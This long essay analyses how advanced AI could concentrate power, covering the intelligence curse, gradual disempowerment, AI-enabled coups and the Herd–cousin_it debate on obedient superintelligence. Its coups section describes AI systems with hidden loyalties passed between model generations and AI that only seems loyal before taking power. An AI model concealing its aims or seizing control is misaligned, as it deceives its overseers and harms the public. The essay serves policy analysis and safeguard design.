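On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement among companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to accept evaluators too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested the whole industry did not need to slow down, and President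 Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Companies caught in the race described above would each prefer that everyone slowed down but would be reluctant to go first. A company near the front might also call for a slowdown to protect its position, so such calls are weak evidence of a company's motives. Amodei's call for evaluators is the most useful part of his proposal for testing companies' statements, because outsiders could check whether a company that claimed to be careful really was.

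### Gaining power in order to prevent harm

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". He meant that people who worry about dangerous AI tend to do things that greatly increase their power, such as raising money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and withholding AI models from the public. He did not accuse them of selfishness, and he thought the right actions often involve gaining some power. But outsiders cannot easily check their motives, since a selfish person would do much the same things.

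Ngo thought that this community sought power more than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions by their results, believe time is short and focus on elites. Critics replied that he was relying on impressions, and that environmental groups such as the Club of Rome, which also addressed elites and warned of disaster, fit his description just as well. Another objection was that his own employer wanted far more power than any campaigner. Ngo answered that people already knew this about AI companies.

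The critics also disagreed among themselves about an old proposal to use the first powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Some saw it as a plan to overpower every government. Others pointed out that it matters who would carry it out, because a researcher who urges a government to act gains almost no power.

Nobody has measured whether safety advocates seek more power than other campaigners. OpenAI's history supports the narrower point that people who fear someone else's power may build their own to prevent it. Ngo recommended that safety advocates focus on informing the public and finding ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated, which would still make sense if their motives later changed.

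### Why a race is not yet authoritarian rule

While several AI companies compete, none of them rules anyone. Customers can switch to a rival, courts can hear claims against the companies, and governments can regulate or close them. The party oligarchies Michels described posed little danger to a country while voters could choose between them, and an AI company with a dominant chief executive likewise poses little danger while it has competitors.

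The race could still lead to authoritarian power if one developer gained such a large lead that neither its rivals nor its government could restrain it. A government might also take over the leading project to avoid falling behind another country. Brockman's 2017 plan listed a "government project" as the stage after the for-profit company, without a date. In either case, someone would still have to deliberately use the lead to escape control, though competition could give that opportunity to a well-meaning person who had not sought it.

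### Governments that no longer need workers

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe a danger that would remain even if no company won the AI race. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. If AI could do everyone's work, the first reason would disappear.

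Suppose a government spends 100 on a girl's education, which raises her lifetime earnings by 500. If it taxes those extra earnings at 30%, it gets back 150. If competition from AI cuts the increase in her earnings to 100, the government gets back only 30. It might find her education easier to afford, because it could tax AI companies, but it would no longer have a financial reason to pay for it.

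Drago and Laine expect companies to first stop hiring junior office workers and then replace more senior staff. If an AI system does the work better at a fifth of the cost, competitors who replace their employees can undercut a manager who keeps his because he likes them, so his good intentions would only delay the dismissals.

Drago and Laine call the wider effect the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that affects many countries rich in oil or minerals. Governments with such income have less reason to make their people productive. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They suggest that people will know the curse is taking hold when ordinary governments' revenue starts to look like that of these two countries.

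Rulers with similar resources have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned about the same from natural resources per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine discuss, attribute the generosity of rulers such as Oman's to credible threats of revolt. The two rulers may also have had different aims. Neither could be removed, so the comparison is better evidence about welfare than about accountability.

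Norway is the main example of a country that escaped both problems. It had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and it has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

Other researchers doubt that oil causes dictatorship. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades, some from before they produced any oil, and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they came to depend on it. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and began to receive most of the profits.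 If they are right, the danger from AI may depend on who collects its profits. A government that owned the leading AI company would be closer to an oil state than one that had to tax many private companies.

Democracies already spend heavily on retired people, who no longer produce much taxable income but do vote, and this is another problem for the theory. The comparison is not exact, because working people support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves. But it shows that people can lose their economic value to the state without losing their influence over it, as long as elections still work.

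Drago and Laine think the incentives will eventually determine the outcome unless people change them. In an example they take from research on ancient warfare, bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and power became concentrated. Iron later let rulers arm whole armies, and inequality fell. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and its extraction still requires some workers.

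The essays on the website The Intelligence Curse reject the idea that the curse is inevitable. They call for developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and to spread control of it widely. The website adds that better institutions alone would not be a stable solution, because the curse may weaken those institutions while people are still building them. More optimistic readers of Norway's example disagree mainly on this point. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large inflow of money, but its government still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

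### Institutions that drift away from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that in the long run even the people who own AI could lose control. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because these systems need people to keep them running. According to the paper, the second reason matters more but is harder to notice, because every society so far has needed people.

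American workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies therefore mostly employ people to make things that other people want. If AI did the work, less money would flow to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Companies that insisted on human approval for every decision would also be slower than their competitors. Employers have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff but not for AI, which gives them another reason to switch to AI.

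Governments would face similar choices, because AI could draft laws, assess claims and advise ministers faster than officials can, and a country that refused to use it might fall behind its rivals. Culture could change too, as AI systems produced and selected more of what people read and watched. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot drew out an erratic personality called Sydney. Their conversations spread online and entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies can now easily imitate Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small so far but see Sydney as an early sign that AI can spread cultural patterns that people did not design.

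Some researchers expect the economic and political changes caused by AI to reinforce one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying against limits on AI, and the resulting laws help it to profit more. They argue that even if people noticed and tried to stop this, the companies and officials who had gained from it would by then have more influence over the response.

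Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people remain rich and continue to vote, but AI systems make so many decisions that elections no longer change much. In the worse one, people cannot afford land and energy that AI can use more profitably, and may not survive.

If no person or group could direct the AI, this would not be authoritarian power in the usual sense, because there would be no ruler to remove. But people would be just as unable to hold anyone to account as they are under authoritarian rule. The argument is most relevant to authoritarian rule before that stage, when owners and officials might still control the AI and could become unaccountable simply because everyone else had lost influence.

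The weakest step in the argument is the one from using AI to losing control of it. If AI systems reliably obey their owners, the owners can reverse any decision whose results they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. But people could use AI to help supervise it, and nobody yet knows how well that would work. No society has replaced most human work, so the argument rests mainly on reasoning and on comparisons with oil states.

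### Six systems already in use

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines which features of AI systems already in use make authoritarian practices possible. It covers Flock Safety's number-plate readers in the United States, police vans with facial recognition in Britain, the Dutch system SlimmeCheck, Israel's military targeting system Lavender, the Chinese policing platform IJOP, and Russia's facial-recognition system Sfera. It traces each through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use, using procurement notices, technical audits and journalists' investigations.

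Researchers found that many of the same features enabled authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to vary significantly between the two. Governments reused ordinary administrative data for policing or political punishment. Gaps in the law left misuse undeterred. Designers encoded traits that identified members of vulnerable groups. The people operating the systems did not properly carry out the human checks that were formally required.

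Sania and colleagues conclude that responsibility is spread among developers, administrators and users. This is a particular problem when many organisations share a system, because each can blame another and none has to answer for the whole. Hume's remark that honour restrains people less when they act together applies here, although the people involved may not know one another.

The study is good evidence that officials in a democracy can adopt authoritarian practices without planning to create an authoritarian state, but it does not show that such practices lead to one. Sania and colleagues selected systems used for purposes such as surveillance and policing, with no comparison group, and could study only those with enough public documents in English. Some of the harm was also intended. Chinese officials used IJOP in a deliberate campaign of repression in Xinjiang, so that case shows more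 about how AI can serve a policy than about how it can create one.

Amsterdam designed a system to select welfare applications for investigation and tried to remove bias before using it. A trial on real applications still produced biased results, and the city then abandoned the system, as Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025. That outcome is encouraging, but officials had clear evidence of a problem and no strong reason to continue. A government that relied on a system for its security would find it harder to stop using it.

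### Whether owners and voters could still change course

Sceptics can point out that people make every choice in these scenarios. Shareholders own AI companies and appoint their directors, and no country lets an AI system own property in its own right. Voters do not need jobs to vote, and they could tax AI profits, give every citizen a share of them or require human officials to make certain decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that these accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If voters or governments can interrupt that progress, they have time to correct mistakes.

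Restraint is possible despite competition, because a law can bind all competitors at once. A nineteenth-century mill owner who stopped employing young children had higher costs than his rivals, but in 1833 Parliament restricted child labour for all of them. AI companies' calls for a common slowdown follow the same logic. The comparison is weaker between countries, since no parliament can bind both the United States and China, and each can verify only part of what the other does.

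The sceptics' case is strongest now, while governments still depend on people's work and AI companies still depend on human employees, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023. It weakens if voters wait to act. Drago and Laine worry that people will try to use their influence only after losing much of it, and Weingast's model suggests why they might wait. A gradual loss involves no obvious breach to unite groups in resistance, and the people who lose their jobs first may get little help from those who still have theirs.

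Voters could create a clear signal in advance. For example, a law might require a referendum on how to share AI profits once taxes on wages fell below a set share of government revenue. Politicians could repeal the law or change how they measured revenue, but they would have to do so openly, while most voters still had jobs and could object.

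## Whether AI would free a ruler from needing other people

Every ruler has needed other people to govern. A president who refused to leave after losing an election would need soldiers to guard him, officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them might refuse. In South Korea in 2024, some soldiers and police enforced martial law half-heartedly, which gave parliament time to end it. If AI could do all of these people's jobs, a ruler might no longer need their consent.

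Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy by using AI where they would once have needed human supporters. The argument concerns future AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, persuasion and military research, and that can control machines able to replace soldiers. In 2025, many researchers and company leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five to ten years.

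### How people could lose the power to refuse

The simplest way for AI to free a ruler from needing other people is a workforce of AI systems that openly obey him. A head of state may want military AI that follows his instructions because a rival country is arming quickly. A chief executive may want AI engineers that do anything legal because ethical objections would slow the work down. Both already have lawful authority to give orders, so demanding obedience seems reasonable, and in a crisis few people would question it. A leader with good intentions could therefore remove a check on his power without planning to abuse it. The danger would appear when he or his successor gave an unlawful order, because nobody would be left to refuse it.

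In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson thought existing US law might allow a robot army programmed to obey the president as commander-in-chief, although this would go against the Constitution's purpose of limiting the president's control over the armed forces.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an army or a government while serving someone else, most likely a senior figure at the company that built them. If companies use AI to build their next AI systems, one generation could pass a hidden loyalty on to the next. Researchers have already trained AI systems to conceal their aims in experiments, but Forethought described the results in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. Detection may also improve, though outside testers could still fall behind if the developer's own AI were much more capable than theirs.

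Even if governments and armies never relied on AI, a small group could gain a large advantage by keeping the most capable systems to itself. Rising costs reduce the number of companies that can compete, and fear of misuse gives those that remain a good reason to restrict access. In 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company limited access to its own staff, a few customers, and partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which could use the model to improve their defences. This was probably prudent, but it let one company decide who could protect themselves first.

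Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He imagined two doubtful steps with a chance of about 40% each, which gives 16%, then wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or a president might make the attempt. He also said that a company might find it impossible to secretly gain control of enough military AI systems, because a real army would probably use hundreds of specialised systems rather than copies of a single one, and military staff already look for foreign tampering.

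Human refusal is also less dependable than the argument suggests. Christopher Browning studied a group of German policemen whose commander offered to excuse them from a massacre, and few accepted at first. AI that reliably refused such orders would be a stronger check than those men were. Replacing people with machines is dangerous mainly if the machines obey one person, and the people who design them will decide whether they do.

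### The loyalty formula with no supporters left

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues did not develop their theory with AI in mind, and nobody has tested whether it applies to a ruler with obedient machines. The table shows the share of his budget that a ruler must pay his supporters, using the earlier formula (1 − d)/(1 − d·W/S), as machines replace supporters and W, the number he needs, falls to zero. The budget is again 1,000, the selectorate S is 100,000, and d, which measures supporters' patience, is 0.9.

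| Human supporters needed | Total he must pay | Payment to each | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 100 | 1 | 900 |
| **10** | 100 | 10 | 900 |
| **1** | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| **0** | 0 | – | 1,000 |

The total a ruler must pay supporters does not fall as the coalition shrinks, because a rival could offer the whole treasury to whoever remained. Machines that replaced nine of ten supporters would save the ruler no money and make the tenth very rich. An engineer who alone could change the AI's instructions might be that tenth supporter. The pressure to pay supporters disappears only when the ruler needs nobody.

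A ruler would lose his reason to serve the public long before he stopped needing other people altogether. In the clean-water example, he prefers to hand out cash once he needs fewer than 1,000 supporters. He might still provide schools and hospitals for fear of a revolt, as rulers such as Oman's may have done, but a loyal machine army could remove that fear too.

Losing the last supporter increases the ruler's spare money only from 900 to 1,000, but it makes a much larger difference to what he can safely do. If an autocrat with ten supporters announced free elections, he would threaten their income and might face a coup. An autocrat with no supporters could hold the elections and leave, but nobody could make him do so or stop him from starving a province instead. If this extrapolation is right, the theory that explains rulers' behavior by their need for support would no longer predict what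 such a ruler did, and his intentions would matter more than those of any ruler before him.

AI would free a ruler from needing other people only if it really were obedient. Davidson pointed out on the AXRP podcast that a president might rely on AI that only seemed loyal, use it to take power and then lose power to it. Such a ruler would still depend on support he could lose, and he would not know the AI's goals.

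### The debate between Seth Herd and cousin_it

If a ruler's intentions would matter that much, it matters what an ordinary powerful person would do with such freedom. In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, debated this with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. They privately exchanged drafts for about a month, each revising his case in response to the other's, and then published the results. Both would prefer that nobody built such AI, or that it followed human morality instead of one person's orders, but they still disagree about how bad it would be if one person controlled an obedient superintelligence.

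Herd thinks Lord Acton's dictum describes a real pattern but gives the wrong explanation for it. In his view, competition for power corrupts people, while secure power would improve most of them. Past rulers who lost their position could be killed, often along with their families. They also needed other people's labour and land, and their advisers lied to them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, richer than anyone before him and able to learn the truth whenever he asked. He could make everyone else wealthy at almost no cost to himself, so he would need only slightly more goodwill than ill will towards them to do it.

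Herd also expects such a ruler's character to change. He believes circumstances do much to shape how people act and eventually what they value. Over decades or centuries, he thinks, a secure ruler would hear criticism, ask his AI whether his critics were right and gradually revise his views. Herd gives a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one powerful person gains control and keeps it. He gives a 1–10% chance that the person most likely to gain control would be cruel enough to produce a terrible outcome.

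Herd stresses that these are guesses on a subject few people have studied. The two ranges add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a merely disappointing future. He thinks a ruler would eventually tire of such a future, but he acknowledges that this kind of reasoning is weak.

cousin_it argues that subjects have usually fared worse as rulers became more powerful and less accountable. A ruler who did not need people's work would have no reason to exploit them, but he would also have no reason to keep them. He might prefer to create new beings that pleased him more. Even a ruler who wanted to help everyone could impose his religion or ideology on them, and they would have no way to object. cousin_it expects rulers to demand AI that flatters them, which would let them lose touch with reality as some autocrats have in the past. If several such rulers competed, those who spent least on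 ordinary people would have the most left for the contest, and would probably win.

Herd defines a good outcome as one that the people living in it, and thoughtful people today, would approve of. By that definition, a world in which everyone was happy and nobody could ever remove the ruler might count as very good, though it would still be authoritarian. Herd expects that a secure ruler would not commit himself to a fixed set of values, because that would mean giving up freedom. The same wish to keep his freedom would make him reluctant to let anyone vote him out. So even if Herd is right about how kindly most people would rule, he gives little reason to expect that such rulers would remain answerable to others.

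### Whether a ruler could ever be secure

Herd's prediction requires that the ruler be safe and know it. Several models of dictatorship support his view that fear makes rulers worse. In Larcom and colleagues' model, a dictator represses people because his past crimes make it dangerous to lose power. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a frightened ruler chooses loyal advisers over competent ones. If a superintelligence removed the danger, both mechanisms would stop.

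But Melnick and colleagues argued that leaders get worse in office because they grow more secure, not because they are afraid. A leader who knows whom to trust can give less to everyone. Herd could reply that those leaders kept something valuable by being stingy, whereas his ruler would not. That reply works for money but less well for freedom, because letting people organise and criticise the ruler could still threaten something he wants to keep.

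A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would still face threats. Another country might build a system as powerful as his, someone might steal control of his, or the AI might not be as loyal as it seemed. One critic of Herd's argument noted that many people today are physically safe but still worry constantly about what others think of them, and that a dictator might try to control culture to protect his reputation. Herd accepted that the desire for admiration would remain. He thought it was much less dangerous than the fear of torture, and that the easiest way to win admiration would be to treat people well. History only partly supports this, since Stalin and Mao both received enormous public admiration while governing brutally.

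A mortal ruler would also need a successor. If each new ruler had a 5% chance of being terrible, around the middle of Herd's range, the chance of at least one terrible ruler in ten would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Herd avoids this problem by imagining someone who keeps power for centuries, which assumes that AI will also overcome ageing. If it does, a country that has a bad ruler can't wait for him to die, as the Soviet Union did with Stalin.

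### Who would win the struggle for control

A ruler would have to win power before he could hold it securely. Herd accepts that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, but he thinks the effect is modest, because people also gain power by being trustworthy and cooperative. He estimates that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, and perhaps far fewer.

Herd's upper estimate of 10% implies a limit on how strong this selection can be. If 1% of people are cruel in this way and they are k times as likely as others to win, the chance that the winner is one of them is k/(k + 99), which is below 10% only if k is less than 11. In the earlier example, ruthless people were twice as likely to win each promotion, so five promotions would make k equal to 32 and raise the chance to about 24%. If only one person in a thousand is cruel enough, the same selection gives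 about 3%, which is within his range. Nobody knows how common such people are, or how strongly selection favors them, well enough to rule out a chance above 10%.

These calculations cover only sadists. Many more people are not cruel but care little about strangers, and a struggle for control of AI might favour them too. Herd thinks they would be harmless once generosity required no sacrifice from them. But Pol Pot's followers killed on a vast scale to create an ideal society, and an indifferent or dogmatic ruler could also kill on that scale without enjoying it.

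One reader raised a different problem, that good people might decline to seize power even when they could do so without bloodshed. Herd replied that their AI could tell them the world would go much worse if they held back, and that they would then overcome their scruples. This makes the winner more likely to be kind, but it also removes the people most committed to accountable government, because someone who would refuse to rule without consent either stays out of the contest or gives up that principle.

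### Whether comfort would improve a ruler

Herd's most original claim is that safety and comfort would make an ordinary person better over time. The laboratory evidence does not support this, but does not clearly refute it. In Bendahan and colleagues' experiments, followers could not remove or punish their leaders, and leaders still chose selfishly more often when they had more power. But those leaders were competing for real money over a few rounds, while Herd's ruler would have everything he wanted and centuries to think.

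A critic in the same discussion argued that comfort often makes people complacent and that moral progress usually begins with discomfort. He compared the ruler to a three-year-old whose AI grants every request and never makes him face a challenge he did not ask for. Few people would expect such a child to grow into the best version of himself. The critic also thought that the way the AI framed questions would influence what the ruler concluded on reflection. An adviser that kept pointing out contradictions might make him more consistent, while another might lead him just as sincerely into a new religion.

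Herd replied that people's values would not need to change, because most already have enough goodwill to ask their AI to improve other people's lives. This claim is more modest and more plausible than his first. If it is right, though, the outcome depends on the values the ruler starts with, and the centuries of moral growth no longer protect anyone from a bad choice of ruler.

A long reign would not guarantee that a ruler improved morally, even if he were quite likely to reflect. Suppose that each year he had a 2% chance of making a lasting commitment to moral growth and a 1% chance of making a request that ended his growth, such as asking never to hear criticism again. He would almost certainly do one or the other eventually, and about a third of the time it would be the request. A longer reign would raise the chance that his character had settled, but not the proportion of cases in which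 it settled well.

The dispute over flattery is similar. Herd thinks that a superintelligence would be too capable to flatter someone by accident, so a ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked. cousin_it thinks rulers would simply ask, and cites what he describes as the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any way. That demand concerned what the AI would agree to do, not whether it would tell officials the truth, so the example supports his view less than it seems to. But Herd concedes that people avoid those who raise painful questions and may tell their AI to flatter them for the same reason. The ruler could get honest advice that was not available to Mao, but only if he wanted it.

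### How well the historical examples fit

cousin_it uses Leopold II to argue that the size of the power gap mostly decides how rulers treat their subjects. The comparison between Belgium and the Congo can't show this by itself, because his power was not the only difference between them, and Mobutu caused far fewer deaths with similarly few limits. Herd emphasises the profit from rubber, and the later fall in its price, which may partly explain why Belgian rule was less brutal, gives him some support.

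Both arguments leave out that rulers would permit abuse even if they gained little from it. Leopold's officers rewarded soldiers for severed hands, although cutting off hands produced no rubber. When nobody could stop a practice, a small advantage to the people carrying it out was enough to keep it going. Machines that earn no wages or commissions might behave better than the Force Publique did, but only if their owner told them to.

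In India, cousin_it says, famines regularly killed millions under British rule and stopped at once with independence. The Bengal famine of 1943 did kill around three million people, and independent India has had nothing comparable. But major famines had already become much rarer in the decades before 1943, and the end of the Second World War removed one cause of the Bengal famine. The government also declared a famine in Bihar in 1967, although relief kept deaths far below those in Bengal.

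China's experience suggests that accountability mattered more than the end of foreign rule. The Great Leap Forward caused a famine that may have killed 30 million people between 1959 and 1961, under a Chinese government that nobody could vote out and no newspaper could criticise. This supports cousin_it's general view that people are safer when they have power over their rulers. It offers less support for spreading AI widely, because a powerful AI system lets each person act alone rather than together with others, as people do when they vote out a government.

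Herd draws the opposite lesson from such famines, arguing that mismanagement under dictatorships has killed at least ten times as many people as malice has, and that a superintelligence would prevent it. His example is a Soviet regional party chief who promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, slaughtered so many animals that output later collapsed, and killed himself in disgrace. Better information would probably have prevented that failure.

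The ratio of ten to one is too high. Nazi Germany deliberately killed well over ten million civilians and prisoners, and even the Great Leap famine killed only about three times as many. The line between ignorance and malice is also less clear than Herd suggests. During the famine, Chinese officials kept collecting grain and punished people who reported hunger, and in early 1933 the Soviet government barred starving peasants from leaving Ukraine. A ruler who knows exactly what his policy is doing may continue it anyway, so perfect information protects people only from harm that their ruler would want to avoid.

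### How generous competing rulers could afford to be

Herd is most optimistic about a single ruler without rivals, and he agrees that a contest among several would be more dangerous. He and cousin_it still disagree about how much competition would leave for everyone else. Herd argues that even 1% of a vastly larger economy would make people richer than they have ever been. If output grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times what the world produces today. cousin_it replies that competition can consume any amount of resources, so a ruler who gives away 1% will lose to one who gives away nothing.

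The size of that disadvantage depends on how generous the ruler is. Suppose two rulers start with equal economies and reinvest whatever they do not give away, and full reinvestment makes an economy grow by 30% a year. If one ruler gives away 1% of output and his rival gives away nothing, his economy grows by 29.7% a year, and after a century the rival's is about 26% larger. If he gives away 20%, his economy grows by 24% a year, and the rival's ends up more than 100 times as large. A ruler who gives away a little might therefore survive a long rivalry, particularly if defence is easier than attack, but one who gives everyone an equal share would not.

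Herd expects the period of intense competition to be short, because one side would win or the rivals would reach a stable peace. Ordinary people would still need to survive that period with whatever the rivals could spare. If the competition continued instead, the secure ruler he describes would not appear.

### One controller or many

The two writers' most practical disagreement is about whether ordinary people should have powerful AI of their own. Herd accepts that spreading power has worked well in the past, but argues that no earlier form of power let its owner quickly create new ones. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, while an AI system that could build better AI or invent new weapons could keep increasing its owner's power. If millions of people had one, defenders would have to be ready for every kind of attack, and the first person willing to strike might win everything.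 Herd fears that only near-total surveillance could prevent this, and that whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power people had hoped to avoid.

cousin_it answers that defenders would have AI as well. If someone designed a dangerous virus, other people's AI could help to find a cure, and governments with larger systems could detect and stop the largest threats. He thinks ordinary people would use their AI mainly to look after themselves and to resist power on a small scale.

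Both arguments depend on how often defence works. Suppose 100 million people had such systems and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of attempting a catastrophic attack. There would then be an attempt about once every ten years. A catastrophe would occur about once in a thousand years if defenders stopped 99% of attempts, and about once in twenty years if they stopped half. cousin_it has given reasons to expect defenders to improve, but none to expect them to stop 99% of attempts, and Herd has not shown that they would fail to stop half.

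Herd and cousin_it agree on more than their debate suggests. Herd favours wide access to AI that cannot yet build superweapons or improve itself without help, and says that control by a small group would be safer than control by one person, especially if the public directed that group. After the debate he wrote that the two main warnings were compatible, and that people should neither leave an elite in charge nor give everyone AI capable of taking over.

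Forethought recommends a course between the two. Developers would offer most abilities to the public but limit the most dangerous ones to several independent groups, such as auditors, government safety institutes and members of more than one branch of government. These groups would also monitor one another's use. Companies already do something similar when they sell access to AI but block some requests. The main difference is that each company now decides alone what to block.

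For the same reason, Forethought advises governments not to merge all advanced AI development into a single national project unless other dangers require it. Several developers could check each other's systems for hidden loyalties, but a single project might be able to invest more in safety and guard its secrets better. Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed national project might be an improvement, because few rules restrained companies or presidents at the time. But he said several regulated projects would probably be safer still.

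### Safeguards and who could remove them

The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the obstacles that AI would remove. Forethought wants developers to train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties or get around security. Governments would promise not to use AI for party advantage, buy military AI from several suppliers, and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. Independent auditors would examine how developers trained their systems, and developers would record who used the most capable ones and for what.

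Requiring AI to follow the law would not stop a government from weakening democratic checks legally. Viktor Orbán's government had the required majority for most of the changes that weakened Hungary's courts, so AI that followed the law would have helped draft them. An AI system that judged for itself whether a lawful step was legitimate might have refused, but it would then have had a veto over an elected government. Voters could not have removed it, and they would have had to trust whoever trained its judgment. Nobody has found a rule that avoids both problems. A reasonable compromise might be for AI to refuse clearly illegal orders and leave disputed cases to people. Under that rule, AI would have refused to help with Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law but not with Orbán's constitution.

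At least one company already instructs its AI models to refuse to help seize power. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes the document's instruction that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Claude's Constitution* compares this refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

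An AI is unlike a soldier because its developer can retrain it quickly, while a general can threaten a soldier but cannot retrain him overnight. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that Anthropic's talk of a constitution risks hiding who has the power to shape AI's behaviour and who is accountable for it. A national constitution is supposed to bind the government, but Anthropic wrote this one for its own product. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is an early draft on extremely difficult questions. Keeping it easy to amend is sensible for correcting mistakes, but it gives little protection against the people who can amend it, as Anthropic showed when it abandoned its promise to pause.

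The table lists who could remove each kind of safeguard and what might make that harder.

| Safeguard | Who could remove it | What would make removal harder |
|---|---|---|
| **A company's rules for its own AI** | The company's leaders | Publishing the rules and writing them into law |
| **Contract terms on government use** | The company and government together, or a government that changes the law | Several suppliers that insist on similar terms |
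| **Independent audits** | A company that withdraws access, if no law requires it | A legal duty to allow audits and protection for whistleblowers |
| **Shared access to the best AI** | Whoever controls the leading system | Other developers with systems nearly as capable |
| **AI trained to refuse** | Anyone able to retrain it or use a version without the training | Requiring several independent people to approve changes |

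Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards but thinks they would still prevent many coups. Removing some of them would require the agreement of other powerful people, who would lose by it. Many leaders would also seek total power only if it were within easy reach. If this is true, a safeguard can protect a leader's good intentions as well as restrain bad ones, because it keeps him from being tempted.

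It also argues that everyone has an interest in such limits as long as nobody knows who will be able to seize power. That argument weakens as it becomes clearer who is likely to be able to. The head of a company with a long lead, or a president who controls the only national project, knows that the limits would mainly bind him.

Selectorate theory suggests that how a ruler's essential supporters are chosen also matters. Suppose a law required ten officials to approve any major order to a country's military AI. The ruler would again need ten supporters, and the theory implies that he could keep them with private rewards while doing nothing for the public. The law would prevent one-person rule but could still leave ten people in charge of everyone else. It would protect the public better if courts, opposition parties and elected legislators each chose some of the ten, and if voters could replace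 the people who chose them.

All of these rules would depend on people to enforce them, at least at first. Weingast's account of constitutions suggests making any attempt to remove the rules as visible as a president taking a third term, for example by requiring a public vote before anyone could change whose orders military AI obeys. This would give citizens and officials a clear signal to act together, but they would need to receive it while the army still had soldiers who could refuse orders.
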